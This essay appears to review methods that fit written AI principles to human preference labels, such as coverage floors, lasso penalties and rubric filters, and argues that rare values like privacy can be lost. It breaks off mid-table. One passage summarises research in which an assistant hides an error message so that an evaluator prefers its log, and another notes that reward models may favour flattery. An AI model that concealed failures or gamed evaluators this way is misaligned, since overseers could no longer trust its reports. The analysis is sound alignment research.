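Real formatting preferences can be larger than this one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired responses and measured how each difference affected the votes. On LMArena, a website where users compare models' answers, headings, lists and bold type distinguished the responses in 45% of cases and raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, that would be a net count of about +860.

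The 10% coverage floor in Inverse Constitutional AI deletes the privacy principle regardless of how well it agrees with the annotators' labels. Without the floor, the ranking by net votes would still put the principle far behind, because its count would be only +100 even if annotators noticed every leak. More careful annotators would therefore not prevent this loss.

Statistical caution does not fully justify the floor either. A principle unrelated to the labels would match 65 or more of 100 by luck about 0.2% of the time. Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate principles in one experiment, and if all 400 were irrelevant and had this coverage, fewer than one would match that well on average. But the floor is a share of the dataset, so the number of supporting pairs required rises from 100 in a dataset of 1,000 pairs to 1,000 in a dataset of 10,000.

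A floor set as a count avoids this, but it can still be high for the amount of data. In *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists criteria on which paired responses differ, and the method merges similar ones. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, this left 711 criteria. The method kept the 40 that each combined at least ten of the original suggestions, and selected 20 of those. Many of the other 671 were probably trivial or specific to one prompt. But the method extracts criteria from 1,000 pairs, so a principle at stake in 1% of cases has only about a 54% chance of arising in at least ten of them.

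A lasso penalty has a similar effect on fitted weights, pushing some to exactly zero by penalizing each weight in proportion to its size. *Chatbots language design* (2021) used one to model users' preferences between two versions of a chatbot's answers, and treated features with zero weight as unimportant for prediction. But people can care a great deal about a feature that isn't important for predicting their choices.

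To see when a principle survives, let v be +1 if it favours the chosen response, −1 if it favours the rejected one and 0 if it is silent. With N pairs and a penalty of λ, the fit minimises

L(w) = −(1/N) Σ ln σ(w · v) + λ · |w|

The slope of the first term is coverage × (σ(w) − agreement). At w = 0, where σ(w) is ½, raising the weight slightly reduces the prediction error at a rate of ½ × coverage × (2 × agreement − 1) and incurs the penalty at a rate of λ. A lone principle that agrees with most labels therefore keeps a positive weight only if

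½ · coverage · (2 · agreement − 1) > λ

The left side is 0.0015 for privacy and 0.03 for formatting, so any penalty between those values deletes the privacy principle and keeps the formatting one. The left side is also the net vote count divided by 2N, so when principles are considered one at a time, the lasso favours the same ones as the ranking in Inverse Constitutional AI. When the fit includes several principles, whether the lasso keeps one depends on how much it explains that the others do not.

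A milder penalty shrinks a rare principle's weight more than a common one's. Setting the slope of L to zero gives σ(w) = agreement − λ/coverage. With λ at 0.001, the penalty has the same effect on the privacy principle as lowering its agreement from 65% to 55%, which reduces its weight from 0.62 to 0.20. The formatting principle's weight falls only from 0.20 to 0.19.

These results depend on choices that developers may regard as technical details. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) fits a logistic regression to preference labels after rescaling each written feature to the same variance. If a developer rescaled the example's votes this way, the limits would become 0.015 for privacy and 0.039 for formatting, and a much wider range of penalties would keep both values. A penalty can also pull weights towards something other than zero. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark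 for commercial writing, learns one set of weights for all tasks, one for each category and one for each task, and its penalties pull the more specific weights towards the more general ones. A task with little evidence about privacy would then take its category's weight for privacy.

Without a penalty, the weight depends only on agreement, as in the earlier regression formula. The privacy principle gets three times the weight of the formatting principle and prevails when the two conflict. Its weight is estimated less precisely, with a standard error of about 0.21 against 0.03, but any bias towards zero is too small to matter here. Thresholds, penalties and rankings therefore erase principles that rarity alone would not, and a developer can change all three without collecting more labels.

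Developers may also deliberately leave out a rare consideration. Tamber and colleagues asked annotators whether each message leaked anything and whether it omitted something the task needed. They trained one reward model on the preferences and the leak labels but left out the omission labels, because annotators had flagged omissions in only 16.7% of cases, too few for a reliable signal. After training with that reward model, the language model Qwen3-8B omitted needed information in 59% of its messages, up from 41%.

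### When missing the leak counts against privacy

Annotators who miss a leak may not choose at random, as assumed so far, because whatever makes a response leak may also make it attractive. The draft that mentions the hospital appointment gives the client a concrete reason for the delay, and may sound warmer and more confident. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive answers over truthful ones. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct link. An assistant tries to install software, fails, and hides the error message. An evaluator who sees only the log prefers one with no error message, so the concealment that the evaluator misses makes the response look better.

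If b rises to 0.8 and everything else in the example stays the same, agreement falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The net count becomes −12, and the fitted weight becomes −0.24. Removing the coverage floor and the penalty no longer helps, because the labels now show a slight preference for leaks, even though every annotator in the example objects to leaks and always votes against any they see.

Some methods prevent the reversal by forbidding negative weights. *EcomWriteBench* does this, as does *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which aims to keep each weight consistent with the meaning of its criterion. The privacy principle would then get a weight of zero. That is better than rewarding leaks, but the principle would not affect the verdict.

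The labels contradict the principle more often than they support it when b(1 − q) exceeds ½. The break-even notice rate is therefore

q = (b − 0.5) / b

When b is 0.8, the break-even rate is 37.5%, so the principle looks wrong if annotators notice 30% of the leaks and right if they notice 40%. When b is 1, the break-even rate is 50%. In this model, a principle therefore never falls below 50% agreement if annotators notice its subject more than half the time, however attractive the other response is.

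It is hard to say how large b is in practice, but the win rates Movva and colleagues measured give a rough idea. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 percentage points. If the discreet response is also the hesitant one, and annotators who miss the leak react only to the hesitancy, b would be about 0.57. Refusals on LMArena lost 31 points, which corresponds to a b of about 0.655. The last column below gives the notice rate needed to reach 55% agreement, the usual minimum in ICAI+.

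| b | What it corresponds to | Notice rate for 50% agreement | Notice rate for 55% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Random choice | 0% | 10% |
| 0.57 | Dislike of hesitant answers in Anthropic's data | 12% | 21% |
| 0.655 | Dislike of refusals on LMArena | 24% | 31% |
| 0.8 | The example above | 37.5% | 44% |
| 1 | Everyone who misses the leak picks the leaking response | 50% | 55% |

A b of 0.8 would correspond to a gap of 60 points, but the largest effect among those Movva and colleagues highlight is 34. The effects also vary in direction. In PRISM, responses that asserted definite opinions did eight points worse than neutral ones. These figures also combine annotators who noticed a feature and disliked it with those who reacted to something else. So 0.8 looks high as an average, though it could hold for some kinds of pairs, especially if the leaking response is more confident and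 detailed and avoids a refusal. At more modest values of b, annotators would have to miss most leaks before the labels favored the leaking responses.

Collecting several opinions on each pair can make the reversal worse. Suppose three annotators judge each privacy pair, and each independently notices 30% of the leaks. At least one of them sees the leak in 66% of the pairs. But with b at 0.8, the majority sides with the principle only 41% of the time, less often than a single annotator would. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, agreement drops to 33%. With b at 0.5, the same procedures raise agreement from 65% to 72% and 86%. Pooling votes moves agreement further from 50%, whether it started above or below. This matters for *EcomWriteBench*, whose main experiments fit the weights to unanimous pairs. Such pairs are easier to predict, and cross-validated agreement in one setting was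 85% on them, against 75% for majority preferences. But if a lone annotator spots a leak and disagrees with the others, the pair is excluded from the fit.

The model leaves out mistakes by the language model that applies the principle. Clifford and colleagues found that different language models applying the same principle favoured the same response 73% of the time, and that a model agreed with itself about 81% of the time. If two models err independently and equally often, 73% agreement implies that each errs in about 16% of cases. This would move the privacy principle's measured agreement from 65% to 60%, and from 44% to 46%. Such random errors weaken the evidence for a principle but cannot move its agreement across 50%.

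The assumption that everyone who notices a leak votes against it is easier to dispute. Some annotators may see the hospital appointment in the draft and think the client deserves an explanation. Their votes also lower agreement, and a developer who overrode them would be ignoring a considered judgment.

### Why held-out labels do not reveal the loss

A developer would normally test a calibrated list of principles on labels set aside beforehand. This test catches principles that matched the training labels by chance, like the very rare ones on AlpacaEval, but it misses overlooked values because the annotators who produced the set-aside labels overlooked them too.

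If the leaking response is always the more confident one in the 100 privacy pairs with b at 0.8, the developer can let either the privacy principle or a principle favouring confidence decide these pairs.

| Deciding principle | Agreement with training labels | Agreement with held-out labels | Agreement if annotators saw every leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 44% | 44% | 100% |
| Confidence | 56% | 56% | 0% |

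The principle that picks the leaking response every time scores higher on the held-out labels. More labels of this kind would only make the 44% and 56% estimates more precise. Cross-validation, which sets aside each part of the labels in turn, has the same weakness. The last column requires evidence from people who know about the leak when they choose.

The overall score would hardly change in either case. Switching from privacy to confidence on these pairs raises agreement across the whole dataset by 0.12 percentage points. When b is 0.5, the labels do support the privacy principle, and replacing it with a coin toss lowers agreement by 0.15 points. Clifford and colleagues' margins of error were about two points when they averaged held-out agreement over 18 combinations of datasets and models, so a developer looking only at the overall score would not notice the loss of the privacy principle.

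*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) tested the effect of shared errors by training models on data with increasing numbers of systematic labelling mistakes. When 25% of the labels were wrong, validation scores stayed high as long as the validation labels contained the same mistakes, even though true performance had fallen.

Overall agreement is an insensitive measure of label errors, even random ones. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of Anthropic's preference data and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved once about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model, and once about 33% were wrong for a larger one. Corrupting the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps reversed 40% of the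 small model's preferences, compared with 23% when Wu corrupted the clearest 30%. Annotators presumably overlook values more often when the difference between responses is subtle, so their oversights may resemble the more damaging case. Wu could detect the corruption statistically, but only by training several models or comparing them with one trained on clean labels, which a developer lacks for an overlooked value.

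Unlimited data would not solve the problem. Lang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, standard training on unlimited comparisons leads a model to maximise how good its behaviour looks from what the evaluator can see. They then supposed that the developer knows exactly what evaluators believe when they see only part of what happened. In some settings, that knowledge is enough to recover the evaluators' values from the comparisons. In others, different values still produce identical feedback, so the comparisons cannot reveal which values the evaluators hold. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity.

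### Filters that throw away the corrections

When a principle and a label disagree over a leak, one of them is probably wrong, and a second look could establish which. Some methods make that second look impossible, including the filter that Liu and colleagues use in *OpenRubrics*. Suppose each of the 100 privacy pairs has its own rubric, whose verdict depends on the leak. With b at 0.8, the filter keeps the 44 rubrics that match the label. In 30 of those cases the annotator saw the leak, and in 14 the annotator missed it but chose the discreet response anyway. The filter discards the other 56 rubrics, and in each case the annotator had missed a leak that the rubric detected.

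The rubrics and labels that survive the filter agree on every pair, so checking them won't reveal that annotators miss leaks. In practice, the filter would also discard badly written rubrics and sound rubrics that the judging model had misapplied, which are the errors Liu and colleagues wanted to remove. But it can't distinguish these errors from the annotators' oversights.

In its selection step, *PReMISE* keeps a criterion only if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one on a sufficient share of the pairs to which the criterion applies. It drops the rest without rewriting them. Roy and colleagues say this step should remove length, for example, because responses in many pairs differ in length but the criterion favors the chosen one only about half the time. A value that annotators hardly ever notice would also favor the chosen response only about half the time. The selection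 step raised judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, measured against human preferences of the same kind. Roy and colleagues warn that "agreement is not validity", meaning that judges can agree on a flawed reading of a rubric, so they test separately whether an attacker can write a bad response that scores well. The warning also applies to annotators who overlook the same value.

*Support Vector Rubrics*, by contrast, keeps returning to contradicted pairs. In each round it collects the pairs that its current criteria rank wrongly or with little confidence, and a language model proposes new criteria to separate the chosen response from the rejected one. It also generates more responses that are meant to be worse than the chosen one. Both steps assume that the chosen response is better, so studying the hard cases does not correct the annotators' mistakes. For the 56 contradicted privacy pairs,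 the method would look for criteria that favor the leaking response, and it could well find some, such as warmth or detail.

Its results include weak evidence that calibration loses rare values. On RubricBench, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, a judge scored 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with rubrics that people wrote for each prompt. On the safety questions, however, it scored 83.8% with the learned criteria and 92.5% with the human-written rubrics. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to "rare, high-stakes distinctions" such as when to refuse and when to add a caveat. But nearly all the safety scores in the comparison are multiples of 1/80, so there were probably 80 questions and the gap would amount to seven of them. The method also learned from *HelpSteer3*, which leaves out unsafe content, so the data may never have contained the missing distinctions.

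### Which premises need evidence

The arithmetic cannot show how often annotators notice the things that principles are about. If they notice more than half of the privacy leaks, false claims or missing warnings, the labels will not count against a principle about them, and removing floors and penalties should preserve most of what calibration would otherwise delete. If they notice one in ten, even a mild preference for confident answers is enough to make the labels count against the principle. To measure this rate, researchers would need to know what each response contained, independently of the annotators' choices.

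Which response people choose after missing something matters as much. If they choose at random, the labels still carry a weak signal that more data can recover, but if they lean towards the worse response, the signal is false and more data will only make it look more certain. The argument is therefore strongest where the fault makes a response more appealing, as with a hidden error or an invented fact stated with confidence.

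Deleting a principle also may not remove the value it expresses. Findeis and colleagues found that a language model with no constitution matched the AlpacaEval labels about as well as one with a constitution, so the judging model evidently has preferences of its own. If those include privacy, it may penalise a leak without being told to. A majority vote over a list of principles uses only the principles on the list, so a deleted principle has no effect on the result.

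Finally, the argument requires pairs that differ on privacy, and it assumes that annotators' real preference is what they would choose after someone pointed out the leak.

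## The case for calibrating to labels

Supporters of calibration argue that principles can be wrong, vague or unimportant to the people who will use the model, and that whoever wrote them is unlikely to notice. A few researchers at one company wrote the 16 principles of Constitutional AI, and a principle in Inverse Constitutional AI may begin as one language model's guess about a single pair of responses. Preference labels come from other people, who have looked at actual responses and may make different mistakes.

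### A check on whoever wrote the principles

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a check of this kind on the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw five to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for changing the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest.

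Some of the 80% agreement could come from the ranking model's earlier training on data about human preferences rather than from the Spec's written rules.

OpenAI also did not base its decisions on the rankings alone. Its reviewers considered risks that arise only across millions of conversations, such as a permissive rule making mass political manipulation easier. Annotators cannot find such risks by comparing two responses, however carefully they read. Participants also judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could rank responses to a request for erotica without thinking about children's safety. Labels like these are therefore a good reason to reconsider a principle, but a weaker reason to delete it.

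Annotator labels can also be an inconsistent check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines people who rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One annotator in PRISM scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points even though the two prompts meant the same thing. Annotators who contradicted themselves more often also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing these annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

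If that pattern is general, pooled labels lean towards permissiveness. But the scale may explain part of the pattern, since an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The annotators also rated single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task.

### When the wording or the judge is at fault

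A principle can match the labels poorly even if annotators share the value behind it. The wording may be vague, or the language model may misapply the principle. Supporters of calibration argue that testing principles against labels exposes these faults before anyone uses the principles in training.

Clifford and colleagues measured how much verdicts depend on the model that reads the principles. They tested six language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena), for 18 combinations in all. In each combination, they used executors, which turn a list of principles into one verdict, to judge held-out pairs of responses. One executor was the language model itself, reading the whole list, and another was a majority vote of the principles. With the same unrefined principles, these two picked the same response in only 73% of pairs.

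In a further test, all six models applied the same 60 principles. Agreement between models was about 73%, compared with 81% for a single model with itself. Refining the principles with ICAI+ hardly changed the agreement between models, which was 72% before and 73% after. Much of the gap comes from the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with the others on 65% to 67% of votes, while DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed with each other on 80%. The figures for individual pairs have wide margins of error, but they suggest that a stronger judge would reduce the problem.

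Refinement also raised agreement between the two executors from 73% to 78%. The language model's accuracy on held-out labels rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, but the majority vote's rose from 60.7% to 64.6%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that a language model given a vague list fills the gaps with its own preferences, which a vote count cannot do. If so, rewording the principles to fit the labels made decisions depend more on the text of the principles and less on the model's preferences.

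This argument supports testing principles more than deleting them. If a principle can score low because of its wording or the model judging it, a low score is weak evidence against the value it expresses. A developer who accepts this would have a second model apply a principle that the labels contradict, and would also try rewording it, before dropping it.

### Longer rules instead of labels

Another remedy for vague wording is to write more detailed definitions. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe definitions for content moderation at Cisco AI Defense, a security vendor where both work. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with decision steps, exceptions and worked examples. Four annotators and several language models used the same definitions to label 392 conversations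 from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The table compares three of the annotators with three models from different companies on judging whether the user intended harm.

| Category | Cases per 1,000 where the three people split | Cases per 1,000 where the three models split | Approximate number of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 | 17 and 15 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 | 118 and 33 |
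| Hate speech | 23 | 14 | 9 and 5 |

Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most models. They concluded that the annotators had relied on intuition instead of the written rules. Some annotators filed a conversation under one category when several applied. Others flagged alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without checking whether it met the definition's conditions. If people do this with the rules in front of them, their labels look like a poor standard for judging principles.

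The evidence is narrower than that conclusion. Berlin and Swanda judged the disputed cases themselves, against documents from their own company, so they have evidence that models follow those documents more closely, but not that models judge harm better. Three models can also agree and all be wrong. About 100 of the conversations resembled a single question, how to download a copyrighted film for free. The definition of non-violent crime covers piracy, but three of the four annotators did not flag it. That question could account for most of the 118 splits, and in the other two categories people and models differ by only a few conversations.

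The annotators could see everything in the piracy question. They may have forgotten a clause in a long document, or thought piracy too minor to count as crime. Either is a mistake when the job is to apply fixed rules. But in preference labelling, annotators usually give their own judgment, and a developer may want to learn that most people would allow this request.

In the same study, labels also exposed a bad rule. The first definition of harassment excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench it missed 26 cases, 17 of which were requests to fabricate defamatory content about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. A later version reduced the share of missed cases from 65% to 48%. In another case, a single annotator flagged a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. Berlin and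 Swanda acknowledge that their definition of hate speech had not covered genocide denial. Annotators who depart from a rule sometimes catch what it left out, though a majority vote would have discarded the flag on the genocide article.

### Values nobody has written down

A written list contains only what somebody thought to include, but people's choices may also reflect things they could not have named. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds an artificial example from 5,000 pairs of short texts about pets, some with toxic remarks added. The simulated users always prefer the text without the toxic remark, whatever its category. Their choices therefore reflect a preference against toxicity, even though no one gives the learning system a rule against it.

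The simulated users' choices contain a trace of the unwritten value because these users react to every toxic remark, a notice rate of 100%. If real annotators missed most of the remarks, their choices would contain little trace of the unwritten value, just as they contain little trace of a written one.

A related argument is that fixed lists go out of date. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that models can exploit rubrics that stay fixed throughout training, and that such rubrics miss requirements that emerge along the way. Their method therefore adds new criteria during training by comparing responses. This is a good reason to keep comparing responses, but not to delete existing criteria.

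*CoVal* (2026) offers evidence on how much written criteria leave out. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues asked participants in OpenAI's survey to rate criteria for each prompt and add their own, which produced about 15,000 usable criteria for 986 prompts. In a follow-up study with new responses, scores based on these criteria correctly predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement between people, which no shared list can predict. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons.

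Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) found an even lower figure in *From Weights to Words*. They had a language model name 15 dimensions on which AI responses differ, such as conciseness and depth, and these captured only 6% of the variation in the responses' embeddings. But most of that variation may not matter to anyone. For moral dilemmas and films, ten named dimensions captured about 15% of the variation, yet they predicted people's choices at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation.

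Their two experiments, with about 450 people each, also show the limits of learning from choices alone, because people could often say something about their values that their choices had not conveyed. Everyone made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the system had inferred from it, and could correct them. For the dilemmas, the corrections improved predictions of left-out choices by 4.5 percentage points when people could confirm or remove a statement, and by 2.3 when they picked from five levels. For films, picking from five levels improved predictions by 2.6 points, while confirming or removing statements brought no improvement.

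### A list that people can read

People can read a list of principles, but they can't tell what a reward model favours by looking at its parameters. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write rubrics that made a judge agree with an existing reward model. They did this for two reward models, one based on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew the company's policies.

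The ordinary users' rubric rewarded concrete deliverables "even if minor inaccuracies" appeared, as well as a confident tone and acceptance of the user's premise. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on these preferences could amplify flattery and invented facts. A developer who can see such a bias can correct it. Movva and colleagues, for example, relabelled harmful examples from LMArena, where users who voted against refusals often chose toxic content instead. This improved safety by 37% without any loss of general performance.

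However, a list does not show what calibration dropped. The overview of the ordinary users' rubric has eight headings, including relevance, accuracy and creativity, but none about safety or privacy. The experts' rubric has a heading that covers both. Without the experts' rubric for comparison, a reader would see no obvious gap. The difference does not prove that ordinary users overlooked privacy, because the two groups also saw different prompts and responses.

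The experts' rubrics also changed during training. Early versions had a safety gate, which capped the overall score of any response with instructions that facilitate harm. Middle versions made safety one category with a default weight of 5%. The last versions dropped most gates and weights, left the balance to the judge, and matched the reward model better. Sodhi and colleagues explain that such gates are brittle and easy to misapply. Still, a safeguard against rare but serious harm disappeared as the fit improved, and the final rubric mentions safety but shows no sign of the earlier cap.

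Publishing the rejected criteria makes such losses visible. Hitzig and colleagues released both the full set, with about 15 criteria per prompt, and a core set of up to four highly rated criteria that do not conflict. For a prompt from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued, the full set includes a clear moral objection to discrimination. The core set covers legal penalties, a challenge to the stereotype and business advantages, but omits the moral objection. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among participants. Both sets matched the crowd's rankings about equally well, so a reader could not have found this omission from the scores.

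Readers may also trust a list more than it deserves. In the film experiment, participants preferred the summaries that included their simple corrections, even though those summaries predicted their choices no better. Sodhi and colleagues also leave open whether removing a criterion from a rubric and then training on the rest reliably changes the model's behaviour as intended.

### Someone has to set the weights

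Weighting principles without using the labels is not neutral. In one list that Clifford and colleagues drew from AlpacaEval, five of the first ten principles express a preference for concrete examples or specific details in slightly different words. If every principle counts equally, specific detail would get five times the weight of a value covered by a single principle, such as privacy. Supporters of calibration say that labels are a better basis for weights than the number of similar principles a model happened to write.

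But Clifford and colleagues found little advantage in fitting to the labels. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on the votes of the refined principles, which let some principles count more than others. The ensemble reproduced held-out labels exactly as often as the majority vote did. Both methods used principles that labels had helped select, so this does not show that unselected principles would do as well. But a developer could remove duplicates and keep equal votes without losing accuracy, as measured against the labels. The developer could also give privacy extra weight because leaks do serious harm. That is also a choice, and supporters of calibration would reasonably ask who made it and on what authority.

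### Can anyone test the charge?

Anyone whose favourite principle fits the labels poorly can say that annotators overlooked the value behind it. For example, someone who wants every answer to end with "consult a professional" could dismiss thousands of contrary labels by saying that annotators never read to the last line. If no label can count against a principle, the labels can't be used to test it, and its author again decides whether it is right.

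Annotators who overlooked a value may also have had no settled view on it. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as answers without any real opinion behind them and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. Only one seemed to reflect a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The classification depended heavily on whether the content seemed worth having an opinion about, so the exact split means little. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every annotator who passed over a privacy leak had a settled view on privacy.

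The same uncertainty counts against deletion. Given the ambiguity Xing described, the labels are no better evidence that annotators rejected the principle than that they overlooked it. A method that deletes the principle assumes they rejected it without testing that assumption.

The claim that annotators overlooked a value is only an excuse unless it names the feature they missed and predicts that they would choose differently after seeing it. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating the question, rewording it, or reordering the responses. These tests can reveal unstable choices, but an annotator who always stops reading after the second paragraph may pass them all. A test for an overlooked value has to point out what the annotator missed, such as a response's last line, and ask them to choose again.

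## The case that values are lost before calibration begins

Annotators who reread a response's last line can change their minds only if that line contains something they care about, and according to the third position, it often does not. On this view, critics blame the weighting of principles for a loss that happened earlier, when developers gathered the prompts, the responses and the candidate principles. For example, if no pair of responses differs on privacy, annotators have no privacy difference to overlook. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the general point that observed feedback is "only as informative as the elicitation process that produced it".

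The remedy depends on when the values are lost. A developer may be able to keep a principle that the labels support only weakly by lowering a coverage floor or forbidding negative weights. Neither change helps if the labels contain no evidence about the principle, in which case the developer needs different prompts or responses.

### How a value fails to reach the labels

A value can be missing from the proposed principles because the models that wrote the responses already respect it. Developers often collect responses from models that have had some safety training. If neither draft of the email to the client mentions the hospital appointment, the pair gives a language model no reason to propose a principle about privacy.

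A value can also be missed because ordinary prompts rarely involve it. For example, a request for a recipe gives the model little opportunity to reveal a secret or help with a crime.

A little arithmetic combines the two routes. Let f be the share of prompts on which a response could violate the value, and p the probability that a response to such a prompt does violate it. If both responses come independently from the same model, then

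coverage = f · 2p(1 − p)

because exactly one of the two responses has to violate the value. With f at 5% and p at 2%, coverage is about 0.2%, or 20 pairs in 10,000. Since 2p(1 − p) is never more than ½, a value at stake in fewer than 20% of prompts cannot reach the 10% coverage floor in Inverse Constitutional AI, however the model behaves. Even a value at stake in every prompt falls short if the model violates it less than about 5% of the time. Pairing a careful model with a careless one helps. If one violates the value 2% of the time and the other 50%, half of the relevant pairs will differ.

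So the better a model behaves, the less its responses can show whether people value that behaviour. This does little harm while developers keep using that model, but it matters more if they use the resulting constitution to train another model that has not learned the behaviour.

The argument excuses calibration only if nobody had already written the principle down. Suppose a developer ran the same coverage test on the 16 handwritten principles of Constitutional AI, using pairs of responses that never differ on some of them. The choice of pairs would explain why the labels are uninformative about those principles, but the developer would still be deleting the principles for lack of evidence.

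Some direct evidence suggests that pairs often lack contrast. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify responses in UltraFeedback and in Anthropic's data as supporting, opposing or neutral on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Chosen and rejected responses took similar stances, and most pairs differed in length, tone or style instead. Training on these pairs usually changed a model's stances little, although on climate change one method raised support by 27 percentage points.

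Bhatia and colleagues then built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model, now strongly increased the model's support on immigration. Reinforcement learning with a reward model hardly changed it, probably because that method penalises the language model for diverging from its starting version. Contrast between the paired responses may therefore be necessary but not sufficient to shift a model's stance. Political stances are also an imperfect stand-in for values such as privacy, which few people oppose outright.

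PRISM offers a weaker hint. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that participants gave their chosen responses an average of 85 out of 100 for safety, the highest of seven attributes. They rated safety's importance to that choice at 72, lower than the rating of about 80 they had given its importance in general. This difference would be expected if most of the available responses were already safe. But factuality shows a similar drop, from 89 to 79, so people may rate any attribute lower when they explain a particular choice.

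### Asking people what they value

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a method, Grounded Constitutional AI, in *Beyond Preferences*. They distinguish contextual principles, which come from people's reactions to actual responses, from general principles, which people hold before seeing any responses. They argue that a principle models already follow will seldom show up in those reactions, and that principles about rare but serious harms will get too little emphasis.

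To test this, they compared two sets of texts. One contains the reasons annotators wrote for their choices in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series as *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The other contains what PRISM participants wrote, before talking to any model, about the principles an AI should follow. The table gives the share of texts with at least one keyword for each theme.

| Theme | Reasons in HelpSteer2 | General statements in PRISM |
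|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factuality | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |

Fairness came up about 16 times as often in the general statements as in the annotators' reasons, and safety about four times as often. However, the two groups were answering different questions. Annotators explaining a choice will mention what seemed to distinguish the responses, while participants describing an ideal AI will mention whatever matters in general. A theme could be missing from the reasons because the responses did not differ on it or because annotators missed the difference, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

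The keywords are also crude. "Kind" counts towards tone, so a participant who wanted no "bias of any kind" would count towards both tone and fairness.

General statements are also an imperfect guide to how people would have voted. Someone may sincerely ask for fairness and still choose the longer answer. Chen and colleagues found that participants who gave an attribute high priority favoured models that other people perceived as strong on it, but did not favour responses that scored higher on text-based measures of it.

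### Building a constitution from both sources

Grounded Constitutional AI takes half of its principles from annotators' written reasons for their choices and half from general statements. For the first half, the contextual principles, a language model turns each reason into one or more principles. The reason can keep the model from guessing wrongly why the annotator preferred a response. In one HelpSteer2 pair, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase this in English, and the other asks at more length what the two words mean. The annotator preferred the longer response because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. From the label alone, a model might have proposed a principle about detail, and the annotator's objection to dismissiveness would have been lost before anyone weighted the principles.

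The method groups similar principles and has a language model summarise the five most central ones in each group. It then scores each summary against the labels:

score = correct votes / (relevant pairs + 9)

The added 9 penalises very rare principles. A principle relevant to only two pairs scores 0.18 even if it matches both labels. But the penalty shrinks quickly as the number of relevant pairs grows. In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs, the privacy principle matched 65 of 100 labels and would score 0.60, ahead of the formatting principle at 0.55. A floor set as a share of the dataset would penalise a rare value much more.

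For the general half, a language model splits each PRISM statement into separate principles. The method then groups these principles, with a minimum group size of about three so that a view shared by a few people can keep its own group. It ranks the groups by how close their principles are in meaning, which Bell and colleagues treat as a rough sign of consensus. This half uses no labels. The final constitution combines the top five principles from each half.

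For comparison, Bell and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. Its ten principles all concern clear, polite, relevant and detailed answers, while the combined list includes "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and a principle about acting impartially. But a list built this way can also omit values. Bell and colleagues quote a PRISM participant who put user privacy among the most important principles, yet none of the ten principles in the combined list mentions privacy. They chose ten for ease of evaluation and suggest using many more in practice.

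They then showed both constitutions to 51 adults in the United States:

| Question | Preferred the combined constitution | Preferred the one from labels alone | No preference |
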